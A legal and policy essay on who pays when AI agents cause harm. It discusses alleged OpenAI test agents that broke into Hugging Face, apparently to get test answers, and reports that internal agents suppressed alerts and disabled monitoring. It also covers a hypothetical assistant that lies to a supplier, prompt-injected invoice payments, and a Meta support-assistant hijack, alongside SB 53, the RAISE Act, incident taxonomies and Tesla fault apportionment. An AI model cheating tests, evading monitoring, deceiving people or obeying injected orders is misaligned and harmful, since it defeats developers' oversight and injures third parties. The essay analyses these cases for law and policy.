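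If every lab has this problem, OpenAI's precautions may have been no worse than normal, but US courts don't accept normal practice as conclusive proof of care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although few tug owners supplied radios at the time. A danger that a whole industry knows about is also easier to foresee. The OpenAI case is less than three weeks old, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

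### Wrongs that require intent

Even if Bonta wins, Hugging Face may recover little. Smalley says the state is seeking to restore money that people and organisations lost, but restitution under the Unfair Competition Law generally covers only money that the defendant acquired. Any money Hugging Face spent investigating the attack and securing its systems did not go to OpenAI, so Hugging Face would probably have to sue separately to recover it.

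In a similar example from Ramakrishnan, a model repeatedly enters a company's online database. It destroys nothing, but the company has to spend a lot of money to understand the threat and protect itself. Tort law offers it no compensation. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), for example, California's highest court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent mass emails to its staff, because the emails had not damaged its computers or stopped them from working. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorized access to computers only if the access is intentional, and OpenAI would presumably say that it never intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

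Many other wrongs require intent. To commit fraud, a person must generally know that a statement is false, or not care whether it is true, and intend somebody to rely on it. False imprisonment requires an intention to confine someone. When an employee commits one of these wrongs at work, the victim can often sue the employer. When an AI agent does the same thing, the developer has no such intention, and the law does not recognise the agent as a person that can commit a wrong.

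Scholars disagree about whether an AI agent can have intentions. Ramakrishnan thinks an agent has them in the relevant sense if it can pursue ends in service of its goals, whether or not it is conscious. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take the opposite view in their 2024 essay *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. A victim who persuaded a court that the agent had intended the harm would still need a rule that made some company liable for it.

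Negligence doesn't require intent, but the economic-loss rule often bars claims for purely financial harm. Suppose the company in the invoice case is short of money and tells its assistant to keep an important supplier from cancelling deliveries. No attacker is involved this time. The assistant falsely tells the supplier that a bank has just approved a large loan, and the supplier ships $200,000 of goods on credit. The company then goes bankrupt, and the supplier sues the developer. A fraud claim fails because the developer didn't intend to deceive anyone. A negligence claim probably fails too, even if the developer never tested the assistant for dishonesty, because the supplier lost only money and had no special relationship with the developer.

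New York's highest court decided a comparable case in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). A lender gave a company credit after relying on an audit report that the company's accountants had prepared carelessly. The lender could not recover its loss in negligence because it had no contract or similar relationship with the accountants. To show how few distinctions this rule makes, Ramakrishnan imagines a stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts saying seemingly intelligent things about the markets. A listener who loses money on the parrot's tips clearly has no claim against the trader. Current doctrine treats the developer of an agent that defrauds people the same way.

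He calls this the "remedial black-hole problem", and it extends beyond financial loss. An AI agent that a shop uses to lock the doors on suspected shoplifters might detain an innocent customer because its developer had not tested it properly. Most common-law courts allow claims for false imprisonment only when someone confined the victim intentionally. A chatbot might have sexualised conversations with a child and cause severe distress, but negligence law covers such distress only in narrow circumstances.

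One way to fill the gap would be vicarious liability, which would treat the agent like an employee and make the developer liable for its wrongs. Ramakrishnan accepts that this would work fairly well for fraud and other intentional wrongs, but objects to it as a general solution because the developer's liability would depend on what information a particular model had or what it did. For example, a user might reveal suicidal thoughts to one chatbot and, a week later, get dangerous information from another on the same company's website. The second chatbot had no record of the earlier conversation, so its answer was not careless, even though the company could have monitored both.

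Employers are also generally liable only for what employees do within the scope of their work. The Hugging Face attack shows how hard that limit would be to apply to agents. The agents were pursuing a task that OpenAI had set, which suggests that they were acting within the scope of their work. But if they were trying to steal the answers, they were also defeating the purpose of the test, and an employee who cheats an employer is usually acting outside that scope.

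### Ramakrishnan's proposed duty of care

Ramakrishnan would keep the claim within negligence law. Courts would recognise a duty to take care not to create and release agents whose behaviour would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did the same. The victim would not have to prove that the agent had a guilty mind or that the developer wanted the harm.

Under this rule, the supplier would have a reasonable claim. A human who invented the bank loan would have committed fraud, and the supplier had some reason to believe a message from its customer's office. The supplier would still have to show that the developer was careless, perhaps by not testing for deception, and that more care would have prevented the loss. A developer that had tested the assistant thoroughly and found no sign of dishonesty would probably owe nothing.

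Developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could base the duty on those promises. He concedes that victims could rarely show they had relied on them. His argument from the developer's role is more persuasive. The developer created the agent and its tendency to deceive, and the people who deal with the agent depend on the developer's care.

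He finds some support for this in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). New York's highest court let a claim proceed against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, because the bank allegedly knew or should have known that he was likely to commit such a fraud. The loss was purely financial, as a dissenting judge pointed out. The comparison is imperfect, since the bank allegedly had warnings about one man, while a developer may know only that its models sometimes deceive people in tests. But a developer has far more control over its model than a bank has over an employee.

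The duty would be narrow, because a general duty to avoid causing financial loss would cover far too much. Even a duty not to help others commit fraud would let victims sue a programming teacher whose pupil became a fraudster. A general duty to avoid emotional distress might make a developer liable for withdrawing a chatbot that users had become attached to. Ramakrishnan leaves open whether a victim should recover after unreasonably believing an agent. Others in the supply chain, such as outside testers, might owe a more limited duty or none.

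It is less clear that the proposal would help Hugging Face. Repeated unauthorized access is a computer crime, but without damage it is not an established tort, so a court would have to base a new duty on the criminal statute. Ramakrishnan thinks this is possible but difficult. He also describes the duty mostly in terms of "releasing" agents, and OpenAI had not released these, so a court would have to extend the duty to agents that escape. That would fit his reasoning, since he argues elsewhere that negligence law should cover a developer's internal use of its models.

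### Systems that the developer never sold

US product liability can't easily fill the gap, partly because it requires a commercial sale or distribution, and OpenAI was testing the experimental models itself. Even if every court agreed that ChatGPT is a product, an internal test would still not be a sale.

Ramakrishnan points out several other ways a model could cause harm without being sold. A thief could steal it from a badly protected server, a foreign power could intercept it on the way to a government laboratory, or a dishonest employee at an outside testing firm could misuse a copy. A developer might also use a separate, unreleased model to watch for abuse of its chatbots. If that model fails to detect a cyberattack, the chatbot that helped the attacker isn't necessarily defective, and the monitoring model was arguably never part of the product.

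Courts could stretch the definition of distribution, but that would affect other rules that depend on it, such as the one that can make everybody in a product's chain of distribution liable for a defect. If courts stopped requiring a commercial motive, a hobbyist who built a free app on somebody else's free model could be liable for that model's faults. The EU's new directive may reach further than US law because it also covers products that a business has put into service without first selling them. It is unclear whether a laboratory test counts as putting a product into service, and Hugging Face could not claim under the directive anyway because it is a company.

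Negligence law has no such requirement, so it would apply if an escaped agent shut down a hospital's computers and patients died. But if an unreleased agent only costs a company money, the company may have no claim under either.

### Laws that start from the harm

Liability also gives developers a reason not to look for incidents or disclose them. Bonta is using OpenAI's own reports as evidence, including, according to Boone, its disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Ramakrishnan finds this incentive especially troubling because the public relies on developers to discover the risks of their most advanced models. He suggests that legislatures could add extra damages when a developer failed to investigate or disclose a harm, but thinks that changing liability rules won't be enough without regulation that applies before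 harm occurs.

California and New York have passed laws that partly do this. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Both apply to developers of foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and both add duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

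New York's law changed considerably before taking effect. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes a compromise that replaced much of the original text with California's but kept some of New York's provisions.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 people | 100 people or more | More than 50 people |
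| Financial threshold | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | At least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | No separate limit | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

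SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on this scale in a single incident. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes an amended New York definition that begins the same way. It covers a model's "development, storage, use or deployment", so it applies to a stolen model or one that its developer uses only internally. California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*.

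The harm must happen in one of three ways. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which would usually be misuse. It might evade the control of its developer or user, which would usually be a malfunction. Or it might act with "no meaningful human oversight", intervention or supervision and carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. All three lead to the same duties, so a developer can't avoid planning for a risk by relabeling it.

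New York's original law listed only two ways: the creation or use of such weapons, and conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human committed it. The crime could be any that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence, a much longer list than California's. Neither definition requires a court to decide whether the model itself had intentions, but a court may still have to ask what a human doing the same thing would have intended.

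The original New York law also had a clause on harm done by "an intervening human actor". Such harm counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Applying the definition would therefore have involved most of the questions in a negligence trial. The bill on the New York State Senate website replaced the entire original article. The clause appears to be gone, since the new definition follows California's, which has no such clause. A developer can still argue that it did not "materially contribute" to what a criminal did, but the state would no longer have to prove each of those conditions.

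### What developers have to report

A catastrophic risk is something to plan for, while the duty to report applies to "critical safety incidents". SB 53 lists four kinds:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, that results in death or bodily injury
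- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

The amended New York definition also includes risky deception, according to an excerpt in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Whether an incident must be reported here depends less on its cause than on its severity. Theft of a model's weights is reportable if somebody is hurt, and so is loss of control, even though it is not a person's wrongdoing. The EU's definition of a serious incident also covers more than malfunctions, though its thresholds are much lower.

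The Hugging Face attack was probably too small to be reportable on the basis of harm, since nobody appears to have been injured and nothing suggests losses near $1 billion. The remaining ground for reporting is deception, which counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to bring it out. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation, so it could say that it was testing for hacking. The state could answer that a test of hacking is not a test of whether agents will deceive their own developer. But the state would also have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and not just escaped unnoticed.

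Many of the 80 or more incidents in Bonta's lawsuit may therefore have required no report under SB 53, whatever caused them. New York's first version would probably have covered more of them. It included incidents in which a model acted autonomously, other than at a user's request, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even when nobody was hurt. New York's lawmakers narrowed the reporting duty more than the change of wording might suggest when they adopted California's approach.

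The caption of the California Attorney General's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. According to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they carry out their own safety frameworks, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law lets the Attorney General challenge a wider range of statements, including those made before SB 53 existed.

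### What counts as meaningful human oversight

SB 53 removes the need to choose between misuse and malfunction at the outset, but part of that dispute returns because its definitions do not specify whose oversight counts. If a criminal closely directs an agent while it attacks a power company, a human is supervising it. On the most natural reading, the attack then falls outside the part of the definition that covers cyberattacks, so the developer benefits from showing that a person was in charge. The same attack probably falls within that part if the criminal gives the agent one order and leaves it unsupervised.

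The table applies the definition to incidents that each cause $2 billion of losses.

| What happens | Is it within SB 53's definition? | What the parties would dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal directs an agent's cyberattack step by step | Probably not | Whether a criminal's supervision counts as oversight |
| A criminal gives an agent one order and leaves it to attack | Probably | Whether one order is meaningful oversight |
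| An agent with a lawful task steals money to complete it | Probably | Whether a human who did the same would be a thief |
| Agents escape from a developer's test and attack a company | Probably | Whether the agents evaded control or their developer let them out |
| AI assistants at thousands of firms pay one thief's false invoices | Doubtful | Whether obeying a stranger means evading the user's control |

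The last row is the invoice case on a very large scale. The assistants' payments do not fit the list of crimes, because a clerk tricked into making them would not have committed theft. The developer could say that the assistants never evaded anyone's control, because they followed instructions, even though those came from the wrong person. The company could reply that an assistant that obeys a thief has escaped its user's control. The law's list of causes may exclude this case, even though the size of the loss would lead a reader to expect the law to cover it.

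These uncertainties matter more for reporting than for prevention. A developer can't know beforehand how closely a criminal will supervise an agent, so it has to plan for unsupervised attacks, and many of the same precautions will work against supervised ones. After an attack, how closely the criminal supervised the agent is a matter of fact, and a developer that wants to avoid reporting the attack has a reason to argue about it.

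A law could avoid most of this by requiring a report of every cyberattack in which a frontier model played a material part, whoever directed it. Regulators would then receive many reports about ordinary criminals, and they would still have to decide what "material" means, since even a model that corrects the spelling in a hacker's email plays some part in the attack.

None of this compensates a victim. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the victim does not receive the money. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislators wrote in their findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. New York's legislators adopted the same words. A victim could quote them to a judge deciding whether developers owe a duty of care, but legislative findings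 do not create one. Hugging Face, or the supplier that believed in the bank loan, would still need a tort claim that covers financial loss.

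## Scoring incidents on several dimensions

A legislature that writes a definition like SB 53's has to put every attack in one of two categories. Researchers who catalogue AI risks and incidents don't have to, and several have replaced the single label with a set of labels, each describing a different feature of the case. Some have also tested whether different people apply the labels the same way, which matters a lot if the labels are ever to be used in law.

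### Entity, intent and timing

Many later studies borrow their labels from *The AI Risk Repository*, by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team collected descriptions of risks from earlier frameworks, and by March 2026 had 1,725 of them from 74 documents. They classified the risks by cause, according to whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Each risk gets exactly one answer to each of these three questions, and "Other" is allowed.

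In a set of AI risks drawn from expert writing, 42% were attributed to AI systems and 38% to humans, while 35% were classed as intentional and 35% as unintentional. These shares don't show how often each kind of harm happens.

Another 21% of the risks went under "Other" on the first question. Some of these arise from interactions between people and AI systems, while the original documents were vague about the rest. The category therefore combines well-understood mixed cases with poorly described ones.

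Slattery and colleagues count a harm as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but they don't say whose goal. In the invoice case, the attacker expected the payment and the company did not. The AI Incident Database applies the same three questions to real incidents, and an editor must record which entity is presented as the "main cause", so the editor again has to choose between the attacker and the assistant.

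Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address human-caused risks with training requirements and AI-caused risks with technical standards. A regulator who did only that would bring back something close to the two-way split. It would also have no measure for the one-fifth of risks classified as "Other".

### Seven dimensions with safety measures attached

The AI governance researcher Ze Shen Chin (2025) describes risks on seven dimensions in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* and attaches safety measures to most of the possible values. Intent and entity are much as in the MIT scheme. Competency is whether the AI succeeds at something people don't want or fails at something they do want. Polarity is whether one agent causes the harm or several do by interacting. Linearity is whether the harm follows from a simple chain of events or from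 feedback and cascades. Reach is whether the harm is limited to those involved in the activity or also affects others. Order is whether the harm is a direct or knock-on effect.

| Dimension | Value | Measures that Chin attaches |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional | Checks on customers' identity; detecting and disrupting malicious use; stronger model security and cybersecurity; documented arguments that safeguards work; controls on AI as a dual-use technology |
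| | Unintentional | Better accountability; analysis of why incidents happened |
| Competency | Competent | Tests of what models can do |
| | Incompetent | Building trustworthy AI |
| Entity | Humans | Tests of what models can do |
| | AI | Developing AI that doesn't act as an agent; making agents' activity visible; governance frameworks for agents |
| | Both | Frameworks for collaboration between humans and AI |
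| Polarity | One agent | None of its own |
| | Several agents | Maps of how agents interact; shared infrastructure for agents; threat modelling for groups of agents |
| Linearity | Linear | Traditional risk management |
| | Non-linear | Safety analysis of whole systems; policies and regulation aimed at structural causes |
| Reach | Internalised | None of its own |
| | Externalised | Impact assessments; systems thinking; design of better incentives |
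| Order | First | None of its own |
| | Second or later | Evaluation in real-world use |

Competency is the most useful addition. Under the two-way split, the agents' attack on Hugging Face can only count as a malfunction, though the agents were very good at breaking into computers. On Chin's dimensions the attack is unintentional and competent, which is a reason to test what the models can do as well as find out why the incident happened.

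The measures fit the invoice case less well. The harm is intentional, so a developer following the table would check its customers' identities, but the attacker was never a customer. Stronger model security would help. Chin doesn't specify whether the developer or the deployer should take each measure, so even a measure that fits a case well creates no duty for either.

Chin applies the dimensions to six broad risks, including biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and a gradual loss of human control. Of the 42 entries in the summary, nine are "variable", meaning the risk has no fixed value on that dimension. For gradual loss of control, Chin lists the AI as competent and the effect as first-order in the summary, but gives both as variable in the main text. Chin also treats the reach of a biological attack as internalised, although most of the victims would presumably have no connection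 to the model or the attacker. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective, and didn't test whether other people would assign the same values.

### A tree of questions about responsibility

The computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, start from accountability for harms to society as a whole. Their taxonomy is a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology, and the first "no" settles the type:

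1. Is there a unified group primarily accountable for creating it? If not, the type is diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm was bigger than expected.
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it was worse than expected.
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, the type is wilful indifference.
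5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If so, the type is state weaponization, and otherwise criminal weaponization.

Critch and Russell's questions sort every case into exactly one type. They point out that this doesn't make a taxonomy useful, since one could also sort every harm by whether it happened on a prime-numbered day of the month. They defend their questions as a guide to where new risks may emerge and which policies might work. Their example of diffuse responsibility is the 2010 "flash crash", when interacting trading algorithms from many companies briefly wiped about $1 trillion off the US stock market.

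One false invoice is far too small for this taxonomy, but suppose that assistants at thousands of firms pay the same thief. If one developer made all the assistants and expected them to matter to society, the type of incident depends on whether the developer also expected a substantial risk. A developer that knew about prompt injection and sold the assistant anyway looks wilfully indifferent. This taxonomy is closer to a court's reasoning than the other schemes are, because the classification depends on what the developer knew.

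It also covers only the creators, so the thief and the companies that removed their payment checks don't affect the answer. If one firm built the underlying model and another built the assistant, each has a reason to argue that no unified group was accountable. If that argument succeeds at the first question, nobody goes on to ask what either firm expected.

### Boxes and scales

Few of these dimensions are really graded. The MIT questions have three categories each, and Critch and Russell's have two. Chin describes a "wide spectrum" between human and AI causes, because AI systems vary in autonomy, but then divides it into three categories. The capabilities, propensities and affordances in the EU's Code of Practice are also headings to fill in, not scales.

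Severity is easier to rank than cause. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort causes into three categories (misuse, misalignment and systemic risk) but rank severity from individual and local harm through catastrophic to existential. Their catastrophic level begins at harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population, so nearly every case that reaches a court would be at the bottom of the scale.

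A more practical scale measures autonomy. With their study of 9,001 incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues published coding instructions that use four levels from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. At the lowest level, a person acts and uses the AI as a tool. At the second, a person approves each of the system's decisions. At the third, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. At the highest, the system acts and nobody reviews the act or can stop it. The person harmed never counts as the reviewer. The assistant in the invoice case is at the highest level, but would drop to the second if a clerk approved each payment.

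China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, sorts risks differently. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) attributes it to the country's most influential AI standards body. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the first version separated risks inherent in the technology from risks in its application. The second adds wider social risks that derive from those applications and introduces graded principles for governing risks. The invoice case would still fall into two categories, since a weakness to hidden instructions would presumably be an inherent risk and a fraudulent payment a risk of application.

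### How far coders agree

If two people who read the same report give it different scores, a duty that depended on the score would depend on who read the report. The formula for Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement that Allmendinger and colleagues used, is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two labels are equally common, coders who guessed would agree half the time. A kappa of 0.74 then means that the actual coders agreed on 87% of cases.

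Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built *RiskNet*, a dataset of AI incidents, by grouping about 265,000 news reports into 54,386 incidents. They reduced the MIT questions about cause to two answers each (human or AI, intentional or unintentional, before or after deployment), which gives eight causal types. Because there is no "Other" option, every mixed case has to count as either human-caused or AI-caused.

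Zhang and colleagues had a language model propose labels for 2,285 incidents. Two experts checked each one, and a third settled disagreements. The experts' agreement (a kappa of 0.74) may overstate the scheme's reliability, because experts who start from the same suggestions are more likely to agree. Zhang and colleagues then trained a model on most of these incidents, tested it on the rest and used it to label the whole dataset.

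| What the coders labelled | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Type of risk | Two models, Allmendinger and colleagues | Kappa 0.88–0.90 |
| Who suffered the harm | Two models, Allmendinger and colleagues | Kappa 0.76–0.83 |
| Where the harm first arose | Two models, Allmendinger and colleagues | Kappa 0.73–0.80 |
| Human or AI cause | Model against experts, Zhang and colleagues | 80% correct |
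| Intentional or not | Model against experts, Zhang and colleagues | 78% correct |
| Before or after deployment | Model against experts, Zhang and colleagues | 94% correct |
| One of four levels of risk | Model against experts, Zhang and colleagues | 54% correct |

The model does worst on the only ordered scale that Zhang and colleagues tested, the EU AI Act's levels from minimal to unacceptable risk. This counts against the hope that grading will be easier than sorting, though it may partly reflect the difficulty of working out a system's legal category from a news story. The model does best on timing, but most incidents happen after deployment, so always giving that answer would usually be right. Its timing result is much worse on a measure that also takes account of rarer answers.

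Every added dimension is another chance to make a mistake. If errors on cause and intent were independent, the model would get both right in about 62% of incidents (0.80 × 0.78). The true figure could be higher, because the same confusing incidents probably cause both kinds of error.

The higher kappas in Allmendinger and colleagues' study are partly due to detailed instructions. Their coders had to support every label with a quotation and follow an ordered list of rules for close cases. The main coder, a large model from Anthropic, reached a kappa of 0.92 with a human on 100 incidents. The second coder was a smaller model from the same company, so the two may make some of the same mistakes, which would count as agreement.

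### Measuring misuse

Allmendinger and colleagues' instructions include a separate label for whether the harmful use was within the system's intended purpose, misuse or unclear. For misuse, the coder also records whether the deployer, a user or a third party was responsible. A system that worked perfectly can still have been misused, and ordinary use counts as within the purpose even when an error causes harm.

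A third party here includes an attacker "acting on or through the system". This avoids the doubt under the EU AI Act over whether someone who emails a stranger's assistant is using it. The invoice case would probably count as third-party misuse. But the coder can give only one answer, so that label would leave out the fact that the company was using the assistant for its intended purpose at the same time.

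The instructions also forbid coders to judge whether a misuse was reasonably foreseeable, because that is a legal question. This is sensible for a dataset, but it leaves out foreseeability, which a developer's liability most often depends on.

The paper does not report what share of incidents received the misuse label or how well coders agreed on it. The nearest figure is that 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents (43%) have the risk type "malicious actors and misuse". This is only a rough substitute, because attacks on an AI system itself belong to another category.

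In April 2026, hackers used simple text prompts to persuade Meta's AI support assistant to link Instagram accounts to email addresses that the hackers controlled. They took over several accounts this way, including the former Obama White House account. As in the invoice case, outsiders gave orders to an assistant that had the power to carry them out. Allmendinger and colleagues coded the incident as a security vulnerability, a category they count under "system failures". Grey and Segerie list adversarial attacks on AI under misuse. Two careful groups can therefore put the same kind of event on opposite sides of the distinction, and good agreement within each group won't reveal the disagreement between them.

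### Misuse in companies' filings

For the 1,901 incidents they matched to companies' securities filings, Allmendinger and colleagues also checked whether the company had named that type of risk, even in general terms. Companies' disclosures covered the relevant type of risk after 67% of system failures. In 42% of incidents of fraud, scams and manipulation, the company disclosed the type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing.

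They explain the fraud figure by who bears the loss. In most of these incidents, a user or third party misused the system, for example to run deepfake advertisements on Facebook, and the victims lost the money. Little of the cost reached the company, partly because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. Because the filings are for investors, a company may have no reason to mention a harm that costs it nothing.

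This is plausible, but the figures only weakly support the idea that companies hide misuse and admit malfunctions. Companies left 33% of system failures undisclosed, compared with 42% of fraud incidents and 50% of all incidents. Disclosure varied widely for other kinds of misuse. Companies left 97% of disinformation and surveillance incidents undisclosed, but disclosed cyberattacks and weapons incidents about as often as system failures. Disclosure seems to depend more on who can make the company pay than on whether somebody misused the system. The researchers could observe only disclosures, not costs, so they can't confirm this.

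The sample also leaves out much of the misuse. The category "malicious actors and misuse" falls from 43% of all incidents to 8% of the matched ones, largely because many of the records name no company that provided or deployed the AI. For example, when an anonymous fraudster uses an unidentified voice-cloning tool, there is no known company whose annual report could be matched to the incident.

### Four scores for the invoice case

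A regulator could score incidents from 0 to 3 on four dimensions: how far anyone intended harm, how autonomously the system acted, how badly it failed and how severe the loss was. The table compares the invoice case with the two easy cases, the fraudster who has a chatbot write scam letters and the patient whose chatbot invents a dose. It assumes that the invoice was for $88,000 and the company is small, that the letters cost their victims a similar sum, and that the patient spends a few days in hospital.

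| Dimension | False invoice | Scam letters | Invented dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| System failure | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Severity | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The scores describe the invoice case better than "misuse" or "malfunction" does. The case resembles the scam letters in intent and the invented dose in autonomy, and the regulator can record both. Adding the scores up would be a mistake, though, because nothing justifies treating a point of intent as equal to a point of autonomy. The invoice case would get 10 points, the dose 8 and the letters 5, but these totals don't identify anyone who should have acted differently.

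A legislature would still need a rule that turns the scores into duties. It could require a report whenever severity is 2 or more, which covers all three cases. It could require the developer to repair any system whose failure scores 2 or more, which covers the invoice and the dose. Or it could make the developer pay unless somebody's intent scores 3. This last rule would restore the misuse defence in numerical form, since the developer would owe nothing for the false invoice.

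A threshold also turns a scale back into two categories. Under the repair rule, the developer would argue that the assistant's failure should score 1, because no known defence stops every prompt injection. The company would argue for a 3, because no assistant should take payment orders from strangers. Their dispute would be much like the old one about whether the assistant malfunctioned, though at least the attacker's intent could no longer settle it.

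### What a court would need

Researchers can tolerate a fair number of wrong labels. If coders mistake misuse for malfunction about as often as the reverse, the errors partly cancel out over thousands of incidents, and the overall shares may still be roughly right. But in a lawsuit, one wrong label can decide the case against the wrong party. Zhang and colleagues accept this limit and recommend their labels for aggregate research rather than for "formal adjudication of individual incidents".

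Courts also treat evidence differently. Allmendinger and colleagues' coders treated a harm alleged in a lawsuit as one that had occurred, whereas a court exists partly to find out whether such allegations are true. It can order a company to hand over internal documents, hear witnesses under oath and decide against the party that fails to prove its case. It would also need separate findings for each party, because the attacker's intent is not evidence of what the developer knew.

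The reliability figures might not hold if courts used the scores. Most journalists who reported these incidents had no stake in how a researcher would later label them. If a reporting duty or a damages award depended on the autonomy score, companies would have a reason to describe an employee who glanced at a dashboard as a person monitoring the system, and their lawyers would draft incident reports with the scale in mind. None of these studies tested coders on accounts written by people who wanted a particular score.

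Incident records could still help a court with the narrower question of whether a developer could have foreseen an attack, which the company in the invoice case has to show. A dated record that hackers had talked Meta's assistant into handing over accounts in April 2026 is useful evidence against a developer that sold a similar assistant that summer, however a researcher had categorized the incident.

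## Dividing fault by percentage

Under comparative fault, US juries already assign each party in a mixed case a percentage of the blame, and the court divides the damages accordingly. Juries do this without the coding instructions or agreement tests that researchers use, and they usually don't explain their figures.

The system replaced contributory negligence, a much cruder rule that most states followed until well into the twentieth century. Under that rule, a victim who had been even slightly careless recovered nothing. Alabama, Maryland and a few others still follow it. The rest generally reduce the victim's damages by the victim's percentage of fault, but most of them award nothing past a cut-off of about half. In those states, on a loss of $1 million, a victim who is 49% at fault collects $510,000 and one who is 51% at fault gets nothing. California and New York have no cut-off, so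 the second victim would collect $490,000 there.

### Who covers a share that nobody pays

The law also needs a rule for when a defendant can't pay. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect all the damages except the victim's own share from any one defendant, which can then try to recover the other defendants' shares from them. If every defendant can pay, the two rules lead to the same result, except that joint and several liability adds a lawsuit between defendants. If one can't, the unpaid share falls on the victim under several liability and on a defendant that can pay under joint and several liability.

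Under joint and several liability, a defendant can owe far more than its share of the fault. In *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987), a woman was hurt on a Disney driving attraction when her fiancé rammed her vehicle from behind. The jury put 85% of the fault on him, 14% on her and 1% on Disney. Florida's highest court upheld a judgment that made Disney pay 86% of the damages. Florida's legislature later abolished joint and several liability in most negligence cases, and many other states have limited it. California, for example, keeps it for financial losses but not for pain and suffering.

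### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Both had been standing beside the SUV.

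Both sides could point to a cause. In its motion against the verdict, Tesla (2025) stressed that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and maintained that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The victims' lawyers said the design was defective because it lacked a limit on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, 2026). Missy Cummings, an expert witness for the victims, said in a podcast that the car's vision system had detected the parked vehicle but that the car neither warned McGee nor braked.

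Before the trial, Tesla argued unsuccessfully that McGee's carelessness was a complete defence. Judge Beth Bloom ruled that his carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She dismissed a manufacturing-defect claim but let the design and warning claims go to a jury. McGee had already settled with the victims and was no longer a defendant, but the jury still had to assign him a share of the fault.

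In August 2025 it put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

| | Full loss, as the jury valued it | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides's family | $59 million | $19.47 million | $39.53 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million | $46.90 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million | $86.43 million |

The court ordered Tesla to pay only its own share of this compensation. For the remaining $86 million, the victims had only what McGee had paid to settle, and few private drivers have that much money. Under the rule in the Disney case, they could have recovered the difference from Tesla. California's present rule would probably have helped them no more than Florida's, because Tesla describes the compensation as entirely for non-financial harm.

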